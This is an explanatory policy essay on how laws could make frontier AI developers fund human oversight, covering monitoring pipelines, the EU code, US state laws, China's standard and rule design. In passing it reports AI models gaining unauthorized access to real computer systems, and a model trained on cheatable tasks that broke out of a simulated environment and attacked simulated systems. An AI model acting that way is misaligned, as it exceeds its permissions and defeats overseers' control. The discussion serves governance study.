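# Enforceable standards for the human oversight capacity an AI developer must fund

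## What it means to make a developer fund human oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the work people do to check what AI systems produce and do, and to stop them when something goes wrong. At frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, this work takes staff, money and a good deal of computing power. Each company mostly decides for itself how much to provide.

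KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) describes a bill by state senator Josh Becker that would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report the investment publicly and undergo independent verification. In Massachusetts, a Senate proposal would make big developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Both proposals raise the legal question of whether a regulator or a court can make a developer pay for a stated amount of oversight, check that it did, and act if it didn't.

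### What the work consists of

Much of the daily work of oversight is reviewing what models write and, increasingly, what they do as agents, systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes in concrete terms when people get involved. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators, which review the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The teams can only judge the cases that the automated stages send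 them.

Oversight also includes testing a model before release, to learn what it can do and whether it misbehaves, and investigating incidents afterwards. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's researchers began re-running the models with details of the environment changed, and examining their internal states, to find out whether they had understood that they were on the real internet.

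Oversight achieves little unless someone can act on its findings. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that reviewing a model without consequence is not meaningful oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this kind of gap in a proposed framework for frontier AI. The framework centers on a mandatory pre-release evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model even if CAISI missed the evaluation deadline.

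Oversight capacity is the people, money, compute, access and authority that a developer provides for checking its systems and stopping them when needed. Compute is the processing capacity a company uses to train, test and run AI systems, measured in operations, chip-hours or cost. Oversight requires compute because machines do most of the first-line monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference is the running of a model, as opposed to its training). If a company monitored a quarter of all its computing this way, the overhead would be about 5 percent of the total. This estimate is separate from the 20 percent of compute that OpenAI pledged to alignment research in 2023.

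### Oversight and safety research

Proposals for a "safety share" of compute usually cover two activities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that the government could require companies to devote a minimum fraction of their compute, such as 25 percent, to safety research with published results. This would include both science done ahead of time and compute used at runtime, for instance for better monitoring.

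Paying for oversight is different from paying for research, and Anthropic's account contains a clear example of each. Its staff and automated tools reviewed the practice tasks on which it trains models by trial and reward, looking for tasks a model could pass by cheating. This review was oversight because it concerned particular systems in use and could end with someone pulling a task from training. Separately, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 such flawed tasks to study the effects. The resulting model would break out of a simulated test environment and attack simulated outside systems. This experiment was research because it did not check a product, though it may improve oversight later.

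The distinction matters to a drafter because a developer could meet a generous safety share entirely with experiments and never add a reviewer to the night shift. Research is also harder to classify than most reviewing. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety work with work that makes models more capable.

### Why a company might fund too little

Review uses people and chips that the company could use for other work. An engineer who can tell whether an agent's actions are dangerous can usually also build products, and a chip that runs a monitor is not serving a paying customer or training the next model. When Anthropic decided in the spring of 2026 that its security had fallen behind, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused development of most new features. That was mainly security work rather than oversight in the sense used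 here, but oversight also takes people away from other work.

Most of the benefits of review go to people outside the company. Suppose that another $10 million of review would cut the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. The expected saving is $50 million, so the review is well worth buying. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, its own expected saving is $5 million, which is less than the review costs. More generally, if review costs *c* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* by *Δp*, the public gains whenever *c* < *Δp* × *L*, but a company that bears a share *s* of the loss gains only when *c* < *s* × *Δp* × *L*. Economists call the part of the loss that falls on others an external cost. For the worst accidents *s* may be very small, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth.

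Competition makes this worse, since a company willing to fund more review may not want to do it alone. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would not bill customers for the overhead, and that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had slowed parts of its development and testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic distinguishes the choices one company can make from the processes a whole field needs to counter "race-to-the-bottom dynamics." In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the sponsors of frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois call for an independently verified, industry-wide agreement to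 pace development until safety research catches up. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, expects the same pressure to make companies take humans out of the loop once the humans stop contributing to it.

This argument is consistent with companies spending something on oversight voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they paused valuable training work in the summer of 2026 without a legal quota. It predicts that the spending will come late and fall short, by an amount that is hard to judge from outside. As Hatheway points out, the companies racing to ship products also decide whether those products are safe, and most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for them. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* concludes that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them.

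### What a law could count

A rule about what a company must spend or staff is an input requirement. For oversight it could count people, money or compute. (Access and authority resist counting. A law can grant a reviewer the right to halt a training run, but it cannot sensibly demand 40 units of that right.)

Headcount seems the easiest measure of oversight capacity, but it requires deciding who counts as a reviewer. Spending has the advantage that accountants already know how to classify it. A draft federal statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball defines AI research and development expenditure as spending recognized under US accounting principles and "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and development. The definition includes personnel and contracted services and excludes some general overhead. A statute could define oversight expenditure in the same way, though regulators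 would then have to decide how "predominantly" applies to the pay of an engineer who spends one day a week on monitoring and the rest on products.

Compute is the resource AI developers fight over most, and it is hard to define. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists some of the difficulties: whether compute used to generate artificial training data counts as training, whether repeated operations count twice when engineers restart a failed run from an earlier point, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. The paper raises these questions to criticize laws that apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute. Many of them also apply to an oversight quota, because any rule that requires a share of compute has to define the total.

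A performance requirement states the result a company must reach and lets the company choose the means, whereas an input requirement, such as "employ 100 reviewers," specifies the means. For example, a company could meet the performance requirement "pause any run with a serious alarm that nobody clears within 30 minutes" with 20 people, 200 people, or much better software. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, also focuses on results. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, describes the bill's single standard as the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, with licensed private verifiers free to improve their methods.

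Rules about results come closer to what the public wants, but compliance is often harder to measure. The AI Futures Project calls compute shares quantitative and verifiable but "imperfect proxies" for the real goal of lowering risk. It regards an enforced ceiling on risk as the ideal, such as a limit of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. It compares this with the US aviation regulator's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Aviation engineers can estimate such a figure from decades of flights and component failures, whereas an assessor of an AI company would rely heavily on judgment. The AI Futures Project accepts that this makes a risk ceiling easier for a hostile or incompetent government to abuse than a compute share, where violations are more clear-cut.

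### Four tests for a requirement

A hypothetical one-line statute might read, "A frontier developer shall employ 100 reviewers." Whether it could work depends on four questions, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next.

The requirement sets a clear number of human reviewers but doesn't define "human reviewer" precisely enough for a developer to comply. The term could mean a person whose paid work is to examine AI outputs, actions or test results and who can escalate or block them. It could also mean anyone who rates chatbot answers for a contractor. It is also unclear whether the 100 must be on the payroll or on duty at the same time. If 100 people each work 40 hours a week, they supply 4,000 hours. A week has 168 hours, so on average about 24 of them are on duty at any moment, before holidays and illness. The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar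 problem in the framework it reviewed, where "severe risk" triggers several duties but is not defined. In its view, defining such terms precisely determines whether anything is enforceable.

Once the statute defines a reviewer, an outside inspector with the payroll and the contracts could count them fairly quickly. Those records would not show whether the 100 reviewers read the alerts or had any real power to stop a run. A company might also move staff between subsidiaries to change the count. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a similar maneuver with research spending. They think it would be fairly obvious in an industry with so few firms, and that courts already have ways to look through corporate structures.

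A developer can be made to fund oversight only if someone has the power to require it. A legislature can usually put a number in a statute, within constitutional limits. An agency has only the powers its statute confers, and a power to collect safety reports does not obviously include a power to set staffing levels. Much also depends on discretion, the room the law leaves a regulator or company to choose among permissible options. If the statute said "sufficient reviewers" and gave no agency the job of choosing a figure, most of the discretion would rest with the company. A government's power may also be narrow. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that, under a draft bill Anthropic circulated in October 2026, the federal government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over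 $1 billion in damage, but only with a judge's approval. A power to block a dangerous release in an emergency would not, by itself, let an official order a developer to hire anyone beforehand.

Lawyers call a dispute justiciable when it is fit for a court to decide, which requires a proper claimant, a legal standard the court can apply and a remedy it can give. The invented statute provides a clear standard, because a judge can easily tell whether a developer with 80 people falls short of the required 100. But it does not specify who may sue, and it provides no penalty. A worried citizen might never get a hearing, and a judge might be reluctant to supervise the hiring of 20 more people.

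Different wordings of the requirement fail in different ways. Under a rule to "employ sufficient reviewers", a company has to guess how many it needs, and an inspector has no number to check against. But courts have long applied open standards such as reasonable care, and a judge could probably find that a developer with no reviewers at all had broken the rule. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses similarly open wording, committing its signatories to appropriate resources for managing risk.

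### The worry that a quota buys compliance

A requirement could pass all four tests and leave nobody safer. A developer told to employ 100 reviewers can hire the cheapest 100 people who fit the definition, or give 100 existing employees a new job title. It may treat the minimum as the right amount. It may even keep people on tasks that software now does better, because the statute requires a set number of people. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly fear that under compute thresholds, companies would game the definitions, regulators would respond with audits, and both would bear the expense without a matching gain in safety. Fathom objects to fixed rules in general, arguing that AI changes faster than any law can.

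Some evidence from inside the companies supports the skeptics. Anthropic found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed warnings from its automated monitors as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. More reviewers of the same kind, using the same criteria, might have dismissed those warnings too. An inspector with a checklist would also have found Anthropic's pre-release auditing in place, but that auditing did not prevent the incidents of 2026. Anthropic later wrote that the auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present."

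But by the spring of 2026, Anthropic was also producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and problems were arising faster than it could filter or fix them. Each flagged task needed a human decision. Anthropic froze changes to these tasks for about a month and in that time flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for faults ranging from cheating to breakage. More reviewers might well have shortened the queue, though part of the remedy was rebuilding the software and the review process. The case for a staffing rule is strongest when work is visibly piling up because there are too few people to do it, and much weaker when the people are in place but their judgment is wrong.

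## What AI laws and codes now require

As of October 2026, none of the main AI laws and codes in the European Union, the United States and China sets the number of reviewers a frontier developer must employ or the share of compute it must devote to oversight. At most, they usually require a company to provide "adequate" or "appropriate" resources. American state laws mostly require a company to publish how it manages risk, and let it decide the size of its risk team. Legal minimums stated as a number, ratio or percentage are very rare, and the few that exist set how many people must check a single item of work.

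### "Appropriate" resources in the EU code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which covers models that can do many different tasks, has the most detailed wording. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on "systemic risk," the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

Companies that sign the chapter commit to giving appropriate resources to the people responsible for managing this risk. Measure 8.2 lists four kinds: people, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. The glossary defines any list that follows "including" as a minimum, and its definitions also cover variants of the same word. The phrase "will include" in Measure 8.2 should therefore make all four compulsory. A developer that hired a large risk team but gave it no computing power to run tests would fall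 short.

The measure sets no amount for any of the four resources. They must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models," and the glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing those risks. If a developer had 40 reviewers and left a thousand serious alerts unread every week, an official could reasonably argue under this definition that 40 was too few. But the company could reply that more reviewers aren't "necessary" if better software could do the work. The preamble supports this reply, because signatories agree there that a provider may reach equal or better safety by more efficient means.

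The glossary also links "appropriate" to best practice, defined as the methods that providers of such models accept as the best available. In recommendations that the Future of Life Institute posted online, the drafters wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would come under the systemic-risk obligations. If all of those companies understaff their review teams, best practice will be a weak standard.

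An appendix goes further on testing, which the code calls model evaluation. Evaluation teams must have adequate staff, engineering support and compute, including enough compute for long, parallel and repeated test runs. They must also have enough time, and the appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. A developer that allowed ten would not automatically breach the code, and it might be able to justify the shorter time if the test was a routine repeat. A company that hires outside evaluators may rely on their assurance that they have enough staff.

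Samwald and colleagues set firm reporting deadlines in the rules on serious incidents. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The first report must describe the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. To meet a two-day deadline, a company needs people who can investigate over a weekend, so the deadline indirectly increases staffing. For staffing itself, the commitment uses the usual general wording, requiring resources "appropriate for the severity of the serious incident."

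The chapter also presumes that a company has divided responsibility properly if it meets several conditions, including having at least one senior executive who supports and monitors risk management without also running research or product development. This is a safe harbor rather than a minimum requirement, so a company can organize itself differently and defend its choice.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators and included a notice that stakeholders should not expect any in the final version. The drafters chose to tighten the reporting commitments instead.

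### What the Commission can do with the code

The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main AI statute, which requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 55 does not mention staff, budgets or compute for oversight. Meta could argue that no EU rule explicitly requires it to provide "appropriate human resources", though it is hard to see how a company could do the evaluations properly without any.

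The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. They include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the rules began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice from Portugal's trade agency, AICEP. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, also expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission in charge of these rules.

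The European Commission has said that it will focus on whether companies that signed the code follow it. Signatories agree to record their key decisions on risk and give these records to the AI Office on request. An official could therefore ask a developer how it chose the size of its review team and who approved the number.

In practice, Measure 8.2 gives officials a strong basis for questioning a company but a weaker one for fining it. Following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act, and a company may prove compliance by other means. A signatory with too few reviewers would lose its easiest way of showing compliance, but the Commission would still have to prove a breach of the Act itself. Whether the Commission could define "appropriate" as a specific number depends on the limits of its powers.

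### Two people for each biometric match

Another part of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and biometric identification. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that makes such a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority," as well as the necessary support.

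An official could try to read "necessary support" as including enough colleagues and time. But Article 26 also preserves "the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out the oversight measures the provider indicated. A deployer could cite that clause against a demand for a particular headcount. A frontier developer comes under Article 26 only when it uses a high-risk system itself, for example to screen job applicants.

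Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a minimum number of human reviewers for remote biometric identification, in which a system recognizes people at a distance by features such as the face. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives this as an example of the Act's specific rules for particular uses. The Act makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate, which could exempt many of the most likely users.

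The rule sets the number of reviewers per decision, so the total number needed depends on how many decisions there are. If a system produces 300 matches a day and each check takes four minutes, checking every match twice takes 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours, which is the work of five people on eight-hour shifts. If the number of matches doubles, the reviewing hours double too, whereas a flat minimum of five reviewers would not change.

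The two-person check works because each match is a distinct event that someone has to decide whether to act on. An AI developer's agents take far more actions, and most are trivial, such as opening a file. Having two people check each one would halt the work. A drafter could use the rule only for a short list of serious actions, and would have to define that list.

Neither article applies yet. The Omnibus moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric systems, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline.

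### Publication and audits in American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI. It requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a framework for their frontier models, according to the bill summary on CalMatters. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists transparency reports, critical safety incident reporting and whistleblower protections as the law's other main parts.

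*California SB 53* (2025) requires the framework to cover how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk and what internal governance it uses to carry out its procedures. The statute defines catastrophic risk in terms of "foreseeable and material" risk. It sets no minimum for reviewers, safety budgets or oversight compute. The public computing cluster it calls for is a state project and places no duty on developers.

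A company could describe its staffing under internal governance, or it could describe its committees in detail without mentioning headcount. If it published a number of reviewers, it would have to implement that part of its framework and could face liability for false statements about it. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but a developer with three reviewers would not be in violation as long as its framework promised no more than that.

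New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach and sets no level of staffing or spending. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as substantially harmonized, so that together they form a de facto national standard. For oversight capacity, that standard requires developers to publish a plan.

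Illinois requires independent audits of large frontier AI developers, which California and New York do not (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it requires developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit is annual and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine gives January 1, 2028 as the start of both the audits and the framework duties for large developers.

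The Illinois audit requirement forces a developer to spend money on outside scrutiny, though the law does not set an amount. It may do little for the developer's own review staff, because an auditor can only check compliance with commitments in the framework. If the framework has no staffing commitment, a very small team is not a violation.

Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, also cover outside checks on developers. SB 813 proposed that state-approved private organizations certify developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Neither proposed a minimum for a developer's own reviewers or spending. Senator Becker's planned percentage would differ substantially from all of these if it survives, though it would count safety research and not review.

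### The White House accord and federal proposals

Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). None of these items sets a minimum for staff or spending, and the accord is not legally enforceable.

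The federal proposals of late 2026 mostly concern results and releases. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a duty of adequacy, but its standard uses "adequate" to describe the state of the risk, not the size of the team. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology criticized depends more on the government's testing capacity than on the developer's. Anthropic's draft bill reportedly includes a power over a model's release. Dean Ball's draft defines spending but does not require it.

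### China's rule on monitoring staff

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, requires providers to have monitoring staff, whose number "shall be appropriate to the scale of the service" (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). Providers must also use the monitoring to improve their systems' output. The standard took effect on November 1, 2025. It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024 that companies could use for their own safety assessments (TC260, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*).

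This is still a duty to have adequate staff, but a bigger service needs more of them. However, "scale" has no unit. A chatbot with 10 million users who each ask one question a day handles the same traffic as one with a million users who each ask ten, so a provider could choose whichever measure suited it. The job also differs from reviewing a model's actions, since the listed duties include following national policy and analyzing complaints from third parties.

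An appendix explains how assessors should check the rule. They read the provider's documents on monitoring staff, judge whether the number of monitoring staff fits the scale of the service, look for records of improvements, and interview the staff about their duties. The provider passes only if every expected result is present, so assessors must pass or fail the headcount without a ratio to apply.

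The same standard sets exact numbers for almost everything else. The bank of test questions for generated content must hold at least 2,000 questions. Assessors should manually check at least 4,000 items of each type of training data, and at least 90 percent of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks. The standard gives assessors no comparable minimum for judging whether a monitoring team is too small.

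The rules on "safety annotation," the labeling of data used to make a model's answers safer, set one minimum for reviewers. At least one auditor must review and approve every item. The same person cannot both label and review within a task, so each hand-labeled item needs two people. The review workload again grows with volume, so 60,000 items at one minute each would take 1,000 hours. Unlike the EU's biometric rule, this requirement is already in force. It applies to the company that provides the AI service, which is often the developer.

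The standard's force is uncertain. Its GB/T prefix marks it as recommended, not mandatory, although it is also meant to support the filing and registration of AI services. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology think it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition in the Chinese industry and how quickly companies release new models. The standard also applies only to services for the public, so it would not cover an agent that a company runs only on its own computers.

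### Where the numbers are

| Instrument | Status in October 2026 | People, money or compute for oversight | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Voluntary; Commission can enforce the underlying Act | Appropriate human, financial and computing resources; adequate staffing and compute for evaluations | Duty of adequacy |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to biometrics from December 2, 2027 | Two people confirm each remote biometric match | Numerical floor per decision |
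| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Applies to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027 | Competent overseers with necessary support | Duty of adequacy |
| California SB 53 | In force | No minimum; published framework | Disclosure duty |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No minimum; published framework | Disclosure duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Annual outside audit, with no set budget | Disclosure duty plus audit |
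| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Introduced in 2025 | No minimum; outside certifiers and auditors | Silence |
| Senator Becker's bill, California | Announced | A percentage of research for safety | Numerical floor, if enacted |
| White House accord | Signed; voluntary | No minimum; outside auditor and board committee | Silence |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the US House | Adequate mitigation of risk, by any means | Silence on resources |
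| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulated | Reported power concerns blocking releases | Silence, as reported |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | In effect; recommended standard | Monitoring staff to match scale; one auditor per safety annotation | Duty of adequacy, with a floor per item |

Only two of the adopted instruments set a numerical minimum for human reviewers, and one of those minimums does not apply until the end of 2027. Both set a minimum number of checks per item (a face match or a labeled piece of data), so the size of the workforce depends on the number of items. None of the adopted instruments sets a minimum for money or compute.

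These laws and codes contain many deadlines in days, revenue thresholds, maximum fines and minimum sample sizes, but they do not specify how much a company must spend on checking its own systems. Neither of the two floors covers the review of training tasks, so a rule copied from either would not have required Anthropic to add reviewers when flagged tasks piled up in the spring of 2026.

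## Choosing between a fixed number, a formula and a duty of adequacy

Suppose a legislature wants a rule that would prevent a backlog like Anthropic's. At a hypothetical company, automated checks flag 2,000 training tasks a week, and a person needs half an hour to review each one, for a total of 1,000 hours. If each reviewer can spend 25 hours a week reviewing, the company needs 40 reviewers. A drafter could turn this need into law in at least five ways.

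| Form of rule | Possible wording | Precision | If flagged tasks double | Who has the discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | "Employ 40 reviewers" | High | Nothing changes until someone amends the rule | Whoever sets the number |
| Formula | "Employ one reviewer for every 50 tasks flagged in an average week" | High, if the law defines "flagged" | The minimum rises to 80 | The drafter, though the company does the counting |
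| Duty of adequacy | "Employ sufficient reviewers" | Low | The company should hire, but may argue that better software is enough | The company, then a regulator or judge |
| Duty to set and justify a number | "Propose a number, show why it is enough, and keep to it" | High once the number is on file | The company redoes its analysis, if the rule requires that | The company, subject to any approval |
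| Performance requirement | "Leave no flagged task in use for three days without a human decision" | High for the deadline, none for staffing | The company must still meet the deadline, by any means | The company |

The formula and the performance requirement both adapt to the workload, but a company can game either of them. It can lower the minimum the formula sets by making its checks less sensitive, so that they flag fewer tasks. It can meet the performance requirement's three-day deadline by having tired people approve everything on the third day. A fixed number gives the company no reason to do either, but it is wrong as soon as the workload changes.

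### Deciding before or after the fact

Legal scholars distinguish rules, whose content lawmakers settle in advance, from standards, whose content a court or official works out after someone has acted. "Employ 40 reviewers" is a rule and "employ sufficient reviewers" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats the choice largely as a question of who has to gather information, and when. A rule takes more work to write because someone has to do the research first. A standard is easier to write, but every company then has to work out what it means, and a judge has to do so again in a dispute. Kaplow also expects people to follow rules more closely, because it is easier to find out what a rule requires.

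In simplified form, if the research behind a rule costs *R*, and each decision about how to comply costs *s* under a standard and *r* under a rule, the rule is cheaper when *R* < *n* × (*s* − *r*), where *n* is the number of such decisions. Speed limits easily pass this test because millions of drivers make the decision every day, but few companies develop frontier AI. Suppose a good study of reviewer workloads costs $3 million, and each of ten developers would spend $200,000 a year interpreting "sufficient" but only $50,000 a year complying with a number. The number would save $1.5 million a year in total and recover the cost of the study after two years, provided it was still the right number by then.

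This reasoning makes a standard look attractive for frontier AI, but it leaves out considerations that favor a rule. A developer that bears only part of the cost of an accident has a reason to interpret "sufficient" in its own favor, and it knows better than any judge what ten more reviewers would cost. Also, if a court explains how many reviewers would have been enough only after a catastrophe, the ruling comes too late to prevent it.

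Kaplow distinguishes when a law's content is set from how complex that content is. A formula with a dozen variables is still a rule, because the drafter fixes it in advance. It may fit different companies better than a flat number does, but it takes more work to write and apply.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, argues that rapid technological change often doesn't call for similarly rapid lawmaking, despite the widespread belief that it does. A drafter who agreed would probably prefer a general duty that courts can apply to new facts. This position is reasonable for harms that are frequent and small enough for courts to learn from, but less so for the rare, severe accidents that motivate most proposals for frontier AI.

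### When the number stops tracking the purpose

The number of reviewers is a proxy for noticing serious problems and stopping them. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how proxies in laws about new technology stop serving their purpose.

One of its examples is US export controls on supercomputers. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the government raised the limit six times by the end of 2000, to 85 billion operations per second, more than 400 times the original figure. By then engineers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines could work. The government kept the measure until 2006.

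A fixed staffing number could turn out too high or too low. If new monitoring software let one person do the work of three, a floor of 40 reviewers would make the company pay for about 27 people it didn't need. If the company began running ten times as many agents, 40 might be far too few. Both could happen within a year, and their effects would not exactly cancel out.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating the purpose in the law itself, so that courts interpret the proxy in light of that purpose. It also recommends reviewing the rule regularly, though it concedes that agencies often treat such reviews as a formality. Its third recommendation, faster updating, is difficult in the United States because agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, take comments and then wait 30 days before the final rule takes effect. There are exceptions, such as the Commerce Department's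 October 2023 ban on selling China the chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fit under its export limits, which took effect in less than a week. An agency setting staffing levels might find it harder to justify that speed than one dealing with national security.

A sunset clause, which makes a provision expire on a set date unless someone renews it, puts more pressure on the agency than a review does, but it also gives companies a reason to stall the renewal. A drafter could reduce that incentive by letting the number expire but keeping the duty behind it. If a requirement of 40 reviewers lapsed, each company would then have to justify its own number until the agency adopted a new one.

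Alternatively, a developer with fewer than 40 reviewers might have to open its records and explain the shortfall, without automatically being in breach. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that a training compute threshold should work similarly, as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it. Under this approach, a badly chosen number would do less harm, but enforcement would be weaker because a company with good lawyers could prolong the process for years.

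### Making the company work out its own number

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a company's work at which they intervene. Technology-based rules specify equipment or steps, roughly as a fixed headcount does. Performance-based rules specify results. Management-based rules require the company to plan by identifying its hazards, choosing its own controls and checking that they work. A duty to set and justify a number of reviewers is management-based.

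According to one theory of regulation, technology-based rules suit industries where companies are alike and methods are stable, and performance-based rules suit problems where the government can measure results cheaply. Where neither condition holds, there is a strong case for requiring companies to plan. Frontier developers do fairly similar work, but their methods change within months, and nobody can cheaply measure how likely a company is to cause a catastrophe. The theory therefore supports a planning duty for a developer's oversight as a whole. It supports a performance-based rule for narrow jobs such as clearing flagged tasks, where an official can measure how long each task waits.

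The food industry has a well-developed planning duty of this kind. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to identify the hazards at every stage of production and the points where they could control those hazards. For each point, the company sets a limit, decides how often to check it, plans what to do if the process goes outside the limit, and keeps records throughout. The company doesn't need advance approval for the plan, but inspectors can review the plan and the records and take their own samples.

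An AI developer could do much the same. It might name the vetting of training tasks as a control point and set a three-day limit for any flagged task. It would then calculate from its own data on volumes and review times that it needs 40 people. An inspector could check the arithmetic and hold the company to that number.

Coglianese and Lazer also model when a plan is unlikely to be carried out. A company first decides whether to plan and then, once it knows what the plan would involve, whether to carry it out. If the company would gain from carrying out the plan, forcing it to plan may be enough, because it will then act in its own interest. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals takes this approach by requiring companies to look for ways to use less, but not to adopt what they find.

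Oversight will often have a negative *M*. In the earlier example of a $10 million review that saved the company itself only $5 million, *M* is minus $5 million. The company will carry out its plan only if the expected penalty for shelving it (the fine times the chance of having to pay it) is more than $5 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation wouldn't be enough unless the company was fined for several violations. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover is $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover, so even a 1 percent chance of the full fine is an expected penalty of $6 million, which is enough. A duty to plan oversight therefore needs to come with a duty to carry out the plan, backed by serious penalties.

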